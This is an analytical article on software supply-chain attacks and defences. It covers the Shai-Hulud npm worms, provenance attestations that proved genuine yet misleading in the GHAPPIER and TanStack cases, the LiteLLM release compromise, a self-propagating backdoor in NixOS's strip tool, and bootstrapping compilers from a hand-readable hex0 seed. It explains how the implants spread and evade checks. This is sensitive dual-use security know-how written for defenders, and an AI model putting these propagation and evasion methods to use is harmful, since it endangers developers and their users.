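On 14 September 2025, GitHub learned of a worm in npm, a malicious program that spreads by itself. The worm, called Shai-Hulud, worked like this:

1. A developer installed an infected package, and its install script started the worm.
2. The worm searched the machine for access tokens, which are secret strings that let a program act on behalf of their owner.
3. If it found a token for publishing to npm, it added itself to other packages that this developer maintained, and published them under their usual names.
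4. Other developers installed those packages, and some of them were maintainers too.

GitHub reports in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* that it removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. A second wave followed within months. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) reports that this wave also raised the version numbers of infected packages so that they looked like ordinary updates, and that it could destroy data. GitHub warned that attackers might keep some stolen tokens and start a new campaign weeks or months later.

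Thompson's implant had to recognise the source code it targeted, but Shai-Hulud needs only a token, so it can keep spreading however often developers rewrite their packages.

IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes cases handled by Sygnia, an incident response company, in which victims had published infected packages and also used them internally. Restoring a cleaned system could therefore start the worm again. People who rebuild a self-hosting compiler with an infected binary have much the same problem.

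New versions of the worm appeared throughout 2026. In May, one called Mini Shai-Hulud infected more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, according to LiteLLM, a company whose software connects programs to AI models. ChainDrop followed in August, and *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) traces it to a compromised GitHub account. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports more than 400 infected packages, while the security company Aikido counted more than 1,300, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. One count may be of packages and the other of individual versions. Unit 42, a security research group, examined one infected package and found that it still contained the genuine library code, so a developer who tested it might have noticed nothing wrong.

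Later that month, a release of openapi-react-query-codegen, a tool that generates code for web applications, contained a worm that could publish itself to npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the Ruby registry. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* notes that this release had valid npm provenance. In September, Aikido found four new npm releases containing a Shai-Hulud program that researchers had already documented. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that npm's malware scanning had missed it.

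### Trusted publishing and provenance attestations

Projects often publish from an automated build, which used to need a long-lived registry token. Anyone who stole that token could publish from any computer. Trusted publishing, which PyPI introduced in April 2023 and npm in July 2025, removes it. Many projects use it with GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's build scripts, called workflows, on GitHub's servers. On npm, a release then goes like this:

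1. The maintainer tells npm once which workflow in which repository may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a short-lived signed token that identifies the repository and the workflow.
3. The workflow sends this token to npm, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with the maintainer's settings.
4. The workflow also uses its identity to get a short-lived signing certificate from Sigstore, a public signing service.
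5. With this certificate, it signs a provenance attestation. This is a statement that contains the package's hash, the source repository, the commit (the exact version of the source) and the workflow. The signature goes into a public log.
6. npm publishes the package and the attestation, and users can check the signature.

PyPI's version is more limited. Nesbitt explains that its attestations record which trusted publisher uploaded a file but do not fully describe the build.

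The system depends on npm identifying the right repository. In October 2026, researchers disclosed that npm had stored the repository's name in its Trusted Publishing settings instead of its permanent ID number. Someone else can take over a name, for example after its owner gives it up. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) puts the exposed packages' downloads at 10 million. npm now cancels settings that nobody has validated within 48 hours.

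Attestations are useful after an attack. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition. Their first malicious releases came from the project's own workflow and had valid attestations. They uploaded later releases with a stolen token and without attestations, so investigators could tell the two groups apart. But an investigator who treated a valid attestation as a sign of safety would have cleared the first group.

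### What the GHAPPIER attestation recorded

On 9 September 2026, an attacker took over the account of the maintainer of dforge-mcp, an npm package that lets AI assistants use other software. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises a report by the security company CloudSEK, which could not establish how the attacker got in but suspects malware on a developer's machine.

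The attacker could already change the main branch, the repository's current version of the source. They edited three lines so that every change to that branch started the release workflow. Fourteen minutes later they rewrote the workflow so it could publish without approval. Their first release, 0.2.20, failed and broke the package's installation. The next, 0.2.21, contained a malicious loader called GHAPPIER and remained the latest version for about 36 minutes.

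The loader was one line in a 99-kilobyte file. The loader did nothing during installation, but when somebody started the program, it ran a chain of four stages, the last of which let the attacker run commands on the machine.

Version 0.2.21 would have passed npm's signature check. Its attestation was genuine and its contents were true, but a user could easily read too much into them:

| What the attestation recorded | What did not follow |
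|---|---|
| The source was in the project's own repository | The maintainer had written or approved it |
| The build used a particular commit | Anyone had reviewed the commit, which was the attacker's |
| The project's release workflow built the package | The workflow was the one the maintainer had set up |

CloudSEK wrote, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." It found that the attacker had exploited no flaw in GitHub or npm. Because npm trusted the workflow, anyone who could change the repository could publish the package.

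In May, Mini Shai-Hulud published 84 malicious packages under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. According to SLSA (2026), the project that defines the provenance format npm uses, the attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code from a separate copy of the repository. An automatic workflow ran the proposed code, which put malicious files into a cache of downloaded packages that speeds up later builds. When TanStack's release workflow loaded the cache, the malicious code read the workflow's identity token from the build machine's memory and published the packages directly.

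The attestations listed the correct repository, workflow and branch or tag. The malware had come through the cache, so someone who read the source code listed there would probably not have found it. An attestation identifies the source that a workflow started from, but it doesn't prove that the package contains only what that source produces.

### The LiteLLM release of October 2026

LiteLLM's main product holds its users' access keys for many AI services, which makes it an attractive target. In March 2026, attackers used a stolen token to publish malicious versions on PyPI. According to Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, LiteLLM responded by adopting trusted publishing, moving its releases to a separate repository and signing its container images. On 21 October, the new release system published malware.

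Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the company's account:

1. In May, somebody accidentally put the master key for an internal AI-agent system into a public repository. The company removed the file but forgot to revoke the key.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used this key to enter the system and took a GitHub token belonging to the owner of all LiteLLM's repositories. The owner had already passed two-factor authentication to create the token, so GitHub did not ask for a second factor again.
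3. With the owner's access, the attacker stole two engineers' tokens.
4. The attacker tried to make the release system fetch its source from a malicious repository, but could not get the change approved. They then used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.
5. One stolen token started the release and another approved it.

Normally, only an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office could approve a release. The company had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to publish bug fixes faster. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

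The malicious version was on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. Downloads include copies for mirrors and automated builds, so the number of infected machines was probably lower.

The package placed three extra files in the directory where Python keeps installed code. Python reads two of them every time it starts, so the malware ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM. It stole passwords, cloud credentials and the keys in LiteLLM's database, and installed a backdoor that fetched new code every hour.

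The attacker targeted AI services more than they used AI to carry out the attack. The malware looked for credentials for Claude, Gemini and other AI tools. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was using stolen Amazon accounts to check which AI models they could access. Wiz recognised this as a common crime in which thieves run AI services at their victims' expense.

### Comparing the package with the source

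LiteLLM's public source was clean. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, describes how the security company SafeDep compared the release's source archive with the public repository, file by file. The tag for version 1.107.0, which should mark the source of the release, pointed to a different commit from the one the archive resembled most closely. Compared with that commit, five files had changed. Four of the changes were harmless, and earlier genuine releases had them too. The fifth was a single added line:

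```
data = "cook"
```

It set the build tool to copy a folder called "cook" into the finished package. The attacker had left the folder out of the source archive, so a rebuild from that archive could not have produced the three malicious files.

An independent rebuild would have given different results in these three attacks:

| Attack | Source of the malware | Rebuild from the public source |
|---|---|---|
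| GHAPPIER | A commit in the project's repository | Also contains the malware |
| TanStack | The build server's cache | Clean, if the rebuilder uses a fresh cache |
| LiteLLM | A separate malicious repository | Clean |

The comparison can sometimes work without a perfectly reproducible build. In LiteLLM's package, three unexpected files would stand out even if every timestamp differed. For GHAPPIER, the best chance of catching the attack was to check for changes to the workflow. CloudSEK recommends an alert on any change to what triggers a release, and such an alert would have come 14 minutes before the attacker could publish.

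### GitHub's countermeasures

Ose and Steindler (2026), in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, described in July what GitHub had changed since March. Several of the changes correspond to attacks described above:

| Change | Attack it hinders | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| npm version 12 does not run install scripts by default | The first Shai-Hulud worm | Malware that starts with the program |
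| Untrusted workflows cannot write to the shared cache | TanStack | Changes by a stolen account |
| With staged publishing, a maintainer approves each release with a second factor | GHAPPIER | Projects that don't turn it on |
| Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, waits three days before proposing a new version | Attacks that people discover quickly | Backdoors that stay hidden for longer |

Attackers were already getting around the first of these. In July, Microsoft (2026) found malware in five releases of packages for AsyncAPI, a format for describing how programs exchange messages. The malware ran when a program loaded the package, and GHAPPIER also ran only after the program started, so blocking install scripts would not have stopped either one.

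Staged publishing is stronger because the workflow cannot finish a release alone. According to The Hacker News' *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks* (2026), the upload waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it. An attacker would have to compromise the workflow and also pass the maintainer's two-factor check. LiteLLM's approval step failed because the attacker's GitHub tokens could both start and approve a release. Staged publishing still gives little protection against a poisoned cache if the maintainer approves the release without examining the package.

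InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) summarises an argument among programmers about the waiting periods. One called a delay the "lowest tech solution" he had seen in a long while. Another replied that delays work even when attackers disguise their code, and give scanners time to examine it. A three-day wait would have protected users from both GHAPPIER and the malicious LiteLLM version, but not from the xz backdoor, which stayed hidden for about five weeks. Waiting on every update also delays urgent security fixes.

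Critics of GitHub's approach wanted package authors to sign releases with their own keys, as packagers for Linux distributions do. A defender replied that a compromised build system would sign malicious packages too. This happened at LiteLLM. Keeping the key on a separate device that the build system cannot use would avoid that problem, but only if the key's owner checks what they are signing.

### Verified code in the same process

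Python includes verified code from HACL*. On a machine with the malicious LiteLLM version installed, the attacker's code ran in every Python process, including any that used the HACL* functions. The malware stole secrets from files, databases and environment variables (settings that programs receive when they start), which it could do without interfering with the verified code.

It could have done so, however, because any code in a Python process can replace a function with another of the same name. A malicious package could replace a verified function with one that copies the secret key, then calls the original and returns the correct answer. The xz backdoor replaced a function in sshd in much the same way.

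Programs in compiled languages face the same danger. Even with the s2n-bignum proofs, another library in the same process can read a key where it is legitimately stored.

Developers can keep a key in a separate process that performs cryptographic operations on request. A malicious package could still request signatures from that process, but it could not steal the key. The separation has to be strict, because the LiteLLM malware also read the environment variables of every other process it had permission to inspect. seL4's verified isolation is useful here if developers put the untrusted packages and the key in different compartments.

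Even if a trusted workflow runs the proof checker before each release of a verified library, an attacker with the same access as in the GHAPPIER case could delete that step, and the package would still have a valid attestation. To benefit from the proof, a user or an independent rebuilder has to repeat the check on the commit named in the attestation and confirm that the package came from that commit.

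### Provers as packages

Provers and their libraries reach developers in similar ways. Many people install Rocq with opam, a package manager for OCaml, and Lean projects usually download their libraries from Git repositories. These libraries can contain programs as well as proofs, such as tactics, which construct parts of proofs while the prover is running. A poisoned library could therefore run malicious code on a developer's machine without an install script.

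An attacker with this access could replace the prover's binary with one that accepts every proof, so they would not need to get a false proof past the original kernel.

The original tool for comparing seL4's binary with its source is a Python program. If someone had run it in a Python installation that contained LiteLLM 1.107.0, the attacker's code would have run inside the checker and could have made it report success for every function. Nothing suggests that the attacker tried this. The package attackers mostly wanted credentials and probably did not care whether their victims' code was verified.

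Proof developers can reduce the risk by pinning package versions and rechecking finished proofs on a clean machine. That machine should have its own copy of the checker and not run the libraries' tactics, because the kernel needs only the completed proofs.

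## A backdoor spread by the strip utility, and toolchains built from a readable seed

Even a freshly installed machine runs programs that somebody else built, possibly with corrupt tools. In July 2026, Malka and colleagues altered strip, one of the ready-made programs used to start building the Linux distribution NixOS, and then built a complete installer from clean source. Nearly every program in the installer was infected.

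The obvious remedy is to start only from programs that someone has read. GNU Guix, another distribution, now builds its compilers from a file of a few hundred bytes that a person can check by hand, and so does NixOS on x86 processors.

### How strip can carry a backdoor

Strip makes a binary smaller by deleting names and other data that the processor doesn't need. It opens a finished program, edits it and saves it, without using the source code.

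NixOS takes its packages from a collection called nixpkgs, which builds nearly all of them in the same way. The build process unpacks the source, compiles it, installs the result and runs strip over the installed programs. Strip can therefore rewrite almost everything in the distribution, whatever language it was written in, whereas a corrupt C compiler directly affects only the programs it compiles.

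Nixpkgs needs a working toolchain before it can build one. The version that Malka and colleagues tested downloaded a bootstrap seed of about twenty ready-made programs, including GCC, a shell and strip. It then rebuilt these from source in several stages, each with tools from the stage before. A tool in such a seed can carry a trusting-trust attack if it meets three conditions:

1. The build relies on a ready-made copy of the tool before it builds the tool from source.
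2. An older copy of the tool modifies each newly built copy.
3. The new copy later does the same job, and so modifies the next one.

Strip meets all three, because strip is one of the programs that strip processes:

```
seed               the attacker has altered strip 0
first rebuild      GCC makes a clean strip 1      strip 0 processes it    infected
second rebuild     GCC makes a clean strip 2      strip 1 processes it    infected
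any package        GCC makes a clean program      strip 2 processes it    infected
```

GCC translates everything correctly throughout, and the source code and build instructions stay clean.

The altered strip is the genuine program with a small piece of code added and its header changed so that this code runs first. Inside strip, the added code copies itself into the programs that strip is about to process. Inside any other program, it performs the attacker's action, except during builds, to avoid making tests fail. In both cases it then starts the original program, which runs as usual.

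This implant is simpler than Thompson's because it only has to copy its own bytes and needs no self-printing program. It should also keep working much longer, because it depends on the file format of Linux programs, which changes far more slowly than a compiler's source code.

Thompson mentioned that assemblers and loaders could also carry the attack, and Malka and colleagues credit David Maynor with pointing to build tools in a 2004 conference talk, though he did not build an example. Malka's team also looked for other tools that could carry it among the nearly forty utilities that nixpkgs calls by name. Patchelf, which edits the library paths in finished programs, meets all three conditions. The copying tools install and cp may meet them, depending on how each package installs its files.

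They rule out tools such as tar and sed because these don't normally rewrite compiled programs. A corrupt tar could still change source code while unpacking it, but it would have to recognise that source, which is also the weakness of Thompson's method.

### The test on NixOS

Malka and colleagues built the NixOS graphical installer for 64-bit x86 from a seed containing the altered strip. Their code printed a harmless message, "You've been pwned!", whenever someone started an infected program.

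| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Packages in the installer | 1,199 |
| Programs that a user can start | 3,799 |
| Of these, programs that run from the command line | 3,791 |
| Command-line programs that printed the message | 3,790 |
| Failed builds | 0 |
| Failed functional tests | 0 |

The infected programs included some written in C, C++, Python, Rust, Go and Lua. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions turn strip off.

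The functional tests start NixOS in a virtual machine and run ordinary tasks, such as using graphical applications and installing the system from scratch. The results show that the implant didn't break the programs. They are weak evidence of how easily somebody would notice it, because such tests check whether features work and don't look for extra code.

CompCert would not have helped, since strip runs after the compiler has finished. Binary-level verification of the stripped file could have caught the implant.

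The Firefox example suggests a simple way to break the chain of infection. If nixpkgs had built one new copy of strip without running the old one on it, that copy would have been clean, and so would everything it processed afterwards. This would work against the prototype, in which only strip infects other files, but an attacker who expected it could use patchelf as a second carrier.

The prototype also cannot infect shared libraries, programs for other processors or certain statically linked programs, though Malka and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to doing so. Other distributions bootstrap differently and may not run strip by default. The implant is easy to find because it prints a message and sits in a part of the file labelled "payload". A real attacker would remove the label, and could make the implant infect only new copies of strip, perhaps for years, until the build reached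 the target program. Starting thousands of programs and watching for odd behaviour would not detect such an implant.

### Getting an altered strip into the seed

The experiment assumes that the attacker can replace one program in the seed but cannot change any source code or build instructions. A discussion among NixOS developers, *Bootstrap-files updates amplifiy exploit of any package into exploit of every package*, suggests that replacing a seed program was once easier than it should have been.

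Nix, the package manager behind NixOS, identifies each downloaded file by its hash. If the build server already has a file with the right hash, it doesn't download the file again. A developer found that the download address in an already approved seed update didn't work. The build had still succeeded because the server already had the file. An attacker who had put a malicious file on the server through some obscure package could therefore have proposed that file as the new seed under a plausible address. This update was harmless, but the developer concluded that nobody was checking the hashes. The developers discussed remedies, including a rule that reviewers must repeat the steps that produced the seed and a code change to force a fresh download.

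Nixpkgs' own instructions, *Bootstrap files*, require new seeds to come from the project's build server, to guarantee that they match the published code. This stops a contributor from uploading a seed made on a private machine, but it would not remove an existing infection, because the server builds the new seed with the current toolchain. The infected strip would process the new seed's copy of strip. The implant would therefore probably survive a replacement of the seed, though Malka and colleagues tested only a single bootstrap.

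The Nixpkgs developers had considered contamination from the seed, and wrote in a code comment that the final build environment must not contain any seed files or anything that the seed's assembler, linker or compiler directly produced. The environment in the experiment satisfied this rule but was still infected, because the rule covers tools that generate code but not tools, such as strip, that edit it afterwards.

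### Whether a second build would expose it

Malka and colleagues argue that neither diverse double-compiling (DDC) nor reproducible builds would detect the attack. DDC replaces the compiler but not strip, they say, so both binaries contain the implant and still match. Rebuilding from the same seed likewise reproduces the infected result.

Whether they are right depends on where the second build gets its tools:

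| Second build | Strip it uses | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Same instructions and seed, on another machine | The altered one | Match |
| A different compiler, but otherwise the same tools | The altered one | Match |
| All tools from an independent source | A clean one | Mismatch |

The first row is the normal case for rebuilders. The build instructions give the seed's hash, so every rebuilder who follows them downloads the same bytes. Ten rebuilders in ten countries would therefore all confirm the infected file. Malware on a single build server, such as SUNSPOT, does not reach rebuilders this way.

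As for DDC, the claim fits the way people have used it better than it fits the method. Wheeler changed only the compiler in his GCC test and left the helper programs alone. But his proof assumes that the first stage translates the source accurately, and a build that uses the altered strip does not. A tester can replace all the tools together:

1. On a system that shares no binaries with the nixpkgs seed, build GCC, strip and the other basic tools from the source that nixpkgs uses.
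2. With these new tools, build the same source again, following the nixpkgs instructions.
3. Compare the resulting strip with the one in NixOS.

The tools from step 1 will contain different instructions from those in NixOS but should behave the same, so step 2 should reproduce a clean NixOS strip exactly. An infected strip has extra code and would not match. An LWN commenter says of GCC that such a mismatch almost certainly means malicious action, but that seems too confident, since Wheeler's tests produced mismatches with innocent causes.

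NixOS adds another innocent reason for builds to differ. Jansen (2025) explains in a bachelor's thesis, *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, that Nix stores each package in a directory whose name includes a hash of everything that went into the build. Programs contain the directory names of the libraries they use, so changing the seed changes all these names, and two clean builds no longer match. The tester would have to replace the hashes with fixed text before comparing the files, and deal with any checksums that depend on them. This seems feasible, but it is more work than running a rebuilder.

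The independent tools could come from another distribution if its binaries share no ancestor with the nixpkgs seed, but that is hard to establish because distributions have built their tools from one another's for decades. Tools built from a seed that somebody has read would make a better reference.

### From hex0 to GCC

Software is bootstrappable if people can build it using only binaries that they can also build from source. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) announced a collection of more than 22,000 package builds that all go back to one 357-byte program, hex0. The start of this chain of builds comes from Jeremiah Orians's stage0-posix project.

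Hex0 reads a text file of hexadecimal digits and writes the corresponding bytes. This is a line from its own source:

```
58    # POP_EAX ; Get the number of arguments
```

Hex0 ignores everything after a # or a semicolon. It combines the 5 and the 8 into one byte with the value 5 × 16 + 8 = 88, which an x86 processor treats as an instruction to take a number off the stack. The source of hex0 is its machine code, byte for byte, with explanations added. The Guix project therefore treats the binary as source, and its manual shows how to produce the same file with two common text-processing tools, though one could also work out the bytes by hand.

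Hex0 can also reproduce itself from its source, but this bootstrap test proves little alone because a corrupt hex0 could pass it. Converting the source by other means is the useful check. A reader must also check the comments, for instance by looking up 58 in the processor's manual.

Writing large programs in this form would be miserable. If a jump says "go forward five bytes" and the programmer inserts a two-byte instruction in between, the five has to become a seven. The next tools remove such chores one at a time. In simplified notation:

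```
hex0            EB 05        jump forward five bytes
with labels     EB end       the tool works out the distance to "end"
with names      JUMP end     the tool also looks up the code for "jump"
```

The main steps of the Guix chain are:

| Tool | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| hex0 | Turns digits into bytes |
| hex1 and hex2 | Labels |
| M0 | Names for instructions |
| cc_x86 | A very small C compiler |
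| M2-Planet | A compiler for a larger part of C |
| GNU Mes | A Scheme interpreter in about 5,000 lines of simple C, and a C compiler written in Scheme |
| tcc | A more complete C compiler, the one on which Wheeler first tried DDC |
| GCC 2.95.3 | An old version of GCC that tcc can build |
| GCC 4.9.4 | A later version, from which the builds continue to current ones |

This chain builds its first copy of strip from source with one of these compilers. It never relies on a prebuilt copy, so strip no longer meets the first of the three conditions. Neither does GCC, which rules out a compiler implant inherited from an old binary.

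The chain goes through such old versions because newer ones are harder to start from. GCC has needed a C++ compiler since version 4.8.0 in 2013, and the GNU C library has needed Python since 2018. GCC gained support for RISC-V processors only after the switch to C++, so developers had to add it to an older version themselves.

People who use the chain must trust the source of every program in it, including the 31 patches that Guix applies to tcc. A backdoor in the source of GCC 2.95.3 could spread into every later GCC, just as Ash 2 infected Ash 3 in Wheeler's "pop-up" attack. Nobody has read all of this source looking for such a backdoor. But anyone can read it, and if a saboteur altered an old release now, people could detect the change by comparing the release with copies archived decades ago.

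Guix's figure of 357 bytes also leaves out a ready-made 25-megabyte copy of Guile, a Scheme system, which Guix still used to run the first builds in 2023. Guile also ran the shell and file utilities used in the early steps, so a corrupt copy could have altered the tools as they were being built. The Guix project described this openly and planned to replace part of Guile's role with Mes.

### Helsing's audit of the seed

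A small seed is useful only if somebody actually reads it. Helsing's *Trusting trust* describes an audit by Helsing, a German defence company that builds its software with Nix. The version of hex0 that it examined has 256 bytes:

| Part | Bytes |
|---|---|
| File header | 52 |
| Instructions for loading the program into memory | 32 |
| Machine code | 172 |

Helsing ran 121 checks on these bytes, and none failed. The code makes five system calls, and Helsing found nothing unexpected among them. The auditors also rebuilt the binary from its hexadecimal source and recorded its hash so others can confirm they have the same file.

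Helsing's auditors then examined the next five tools, up to the small C compiler. None of these could use the network or start other programs, which is reassuring, but a corrupt assembler could do harm without either ability. It already has permission to write the next tool, so it could add an implant there without making any unusual system calls. Helsing's other check matters more for this kind of attack. The auditors compared each early tool with three separate descriptions of the same program, one in hexadecimal and two in different assembly languages. An implant in the binary would escape notice only if it appeared in all three.

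The audit found a few minor faults. The early assemblers don't check whether they opened their input file, so they fail silently if it is missing. One shift instruction had a slightly wrong name. Neither fault is a security hole, but they suggest that the auditors looked closely.

Helsing's claim that a self-copying compiler backdoor has "simply nowhere" to hide in this chain is slightly overstated, because the byte-level audit stops at the small C compiler. Everything above it, from M2-Planet to GCC, depends on source code that the audit did not cover. Helsing also acknowledges that it still trusts the kernel and operating system on which the audit ran.

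It describes another gap, which it calls a loop. Nix runs every step of the bootstrap, and Helsing had compiled its copy of Nix from source with an ordinary distribution's compiler. A backdoor in that compiler could have spread to Nix, which could then interfere with the tools it builds. Helsing proposes to rebuild Nix with the audited toolchain and compare the result with the original copy.

A mismatch would be informative, but a match would be weaker evidence than Helsing implies, because the suspect Nix would be running the rebuild and could reinsert its backdoor, as Goerigk's compiler did. Building Nix without using Nix would be safer.

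### What Guix and NixOS build from source today

Most Linux distributions don't bootstrap this way. As Jansen notes, they usually compile their compilers with existing binaries of the same compilers.

Guix has built its C toolchain from hex0 since 2023, at first only on x86 processors. Nixpkgs followed on 28 January 2026, according to *Please review the draft for January's report* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2026). The forum thread in which Jansen announced the thesis, *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, shows that other developers made the Nixpkgs change separately and happened to finish at about the same time. Nieuwenhuizen, who wrote GNU Mes, and Reproducible Builds nevertheless both connect the change with the thesis.

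A developer confirmed in the chat room *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026) that the old ready-made toolchain was gone on the affected platforms. The particular attack that Malka and colleagues demonstrated therefore no longer has a starting point in current nixpkgs for x86, though it still has one on other processors. Nixpkgs received a new ready-made seed for RISC-V that its build server had produced on 24 February 2026, and developers described their work on source bootstraps for ARM and RISC-V as very experimental.

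Even on x86, the change covers only the C toolchain and what people can build from it. Nixpkgs still uses prebuilt compilers for Rust and Go. The independent compiler mrustc can build Rust 1.74, but according to *Nixpkgs Stdenv*, reaching the current release would take about 20 more builds, each using the previous version. The developers worry that such chains keep getting longer and that any change early in a chain means rebuilding everything after it.

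Java shows how much work it can take to bootstrap one language from source. Its compiler is written in Java, and Zakaria notes in *Nix finally has a source-bootstrapped OpenJDK* (2026) that nearly every distribution builds its Java system with a downloaded one. Nixpkgs uses a 135-megabyte binary. Guix instead starts with Jikes, an old Java compiler written in C++, and works up through 19 complete builds of Java's development kit. By Zakaria's count, 876 build steps exist only because of this chain, compared with two in nixpkgs. He has made Guix's version available to Nix users.

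Nixpkgs also makes trade-offs within the C chain. In *Nixpkgs Stdenv*, a developer said in May that live-bootstrap, a stricter project, goes much further in removing binaries and pre-generated files. These files include configure scripts, the kind of build material in which the xz attackers hid their changes.

Most NixOS users never run the bootstrap chain, because Nix by default downloads finished packages from the project's servers if they are available. These users benefit from the chain only if the servers supply untampered packages, or if others repeat the chain and publish a comparison. Bootstrapping therefore needs reproducible builds, which let other people confirm that their toolchain is the same as the bootstrapped one.

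### Kernel, firmware and processor

After the January change, a nixpkgs developer listed what the C toolchain still needed besides source code: the hex0 seed, a program that carries out Nix's build instructions, a running Linux kernel, and x86 hardware with its firmware.

Jansen's thesis deals with Nix and the kernel. The build begins with live-bootstrap, which produces a small Linux system without using Nix. This system builds Nix, which then builds a complete NixOS installation from its own hand-checkable seed. This removes the circular dependency that Helsing left in place. Three runs in a virtual machine each took between 17 and 18 hours. The machine had no network connection, so unchecked files could not arrive that way. The finished system still contained a Rust compiler from a prebuilt binary, because even a basic NixOS system needs Rust.

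The remaining risks are the firmware, which starts the machine, and the processor. An implant in either could change the bytes that hex0 writes, even if the audit of hex0 was correct. Nobody can read a finished processor the way Helsing read 256 bytes, so the practical defence is to run the chain on machines from different manufacturers and compare the results. Live-bootstrap makes this fairly easy because it checks the packages it builds against recorded hashes. Jansen completed the chain in a virtual machine on an AMD processor and again on an older Intel laptop, so the checked packages presumably came out the same on both. To evade this comparison, an attacker would need implants in both makers' hardware that change the same bytes in the same way.
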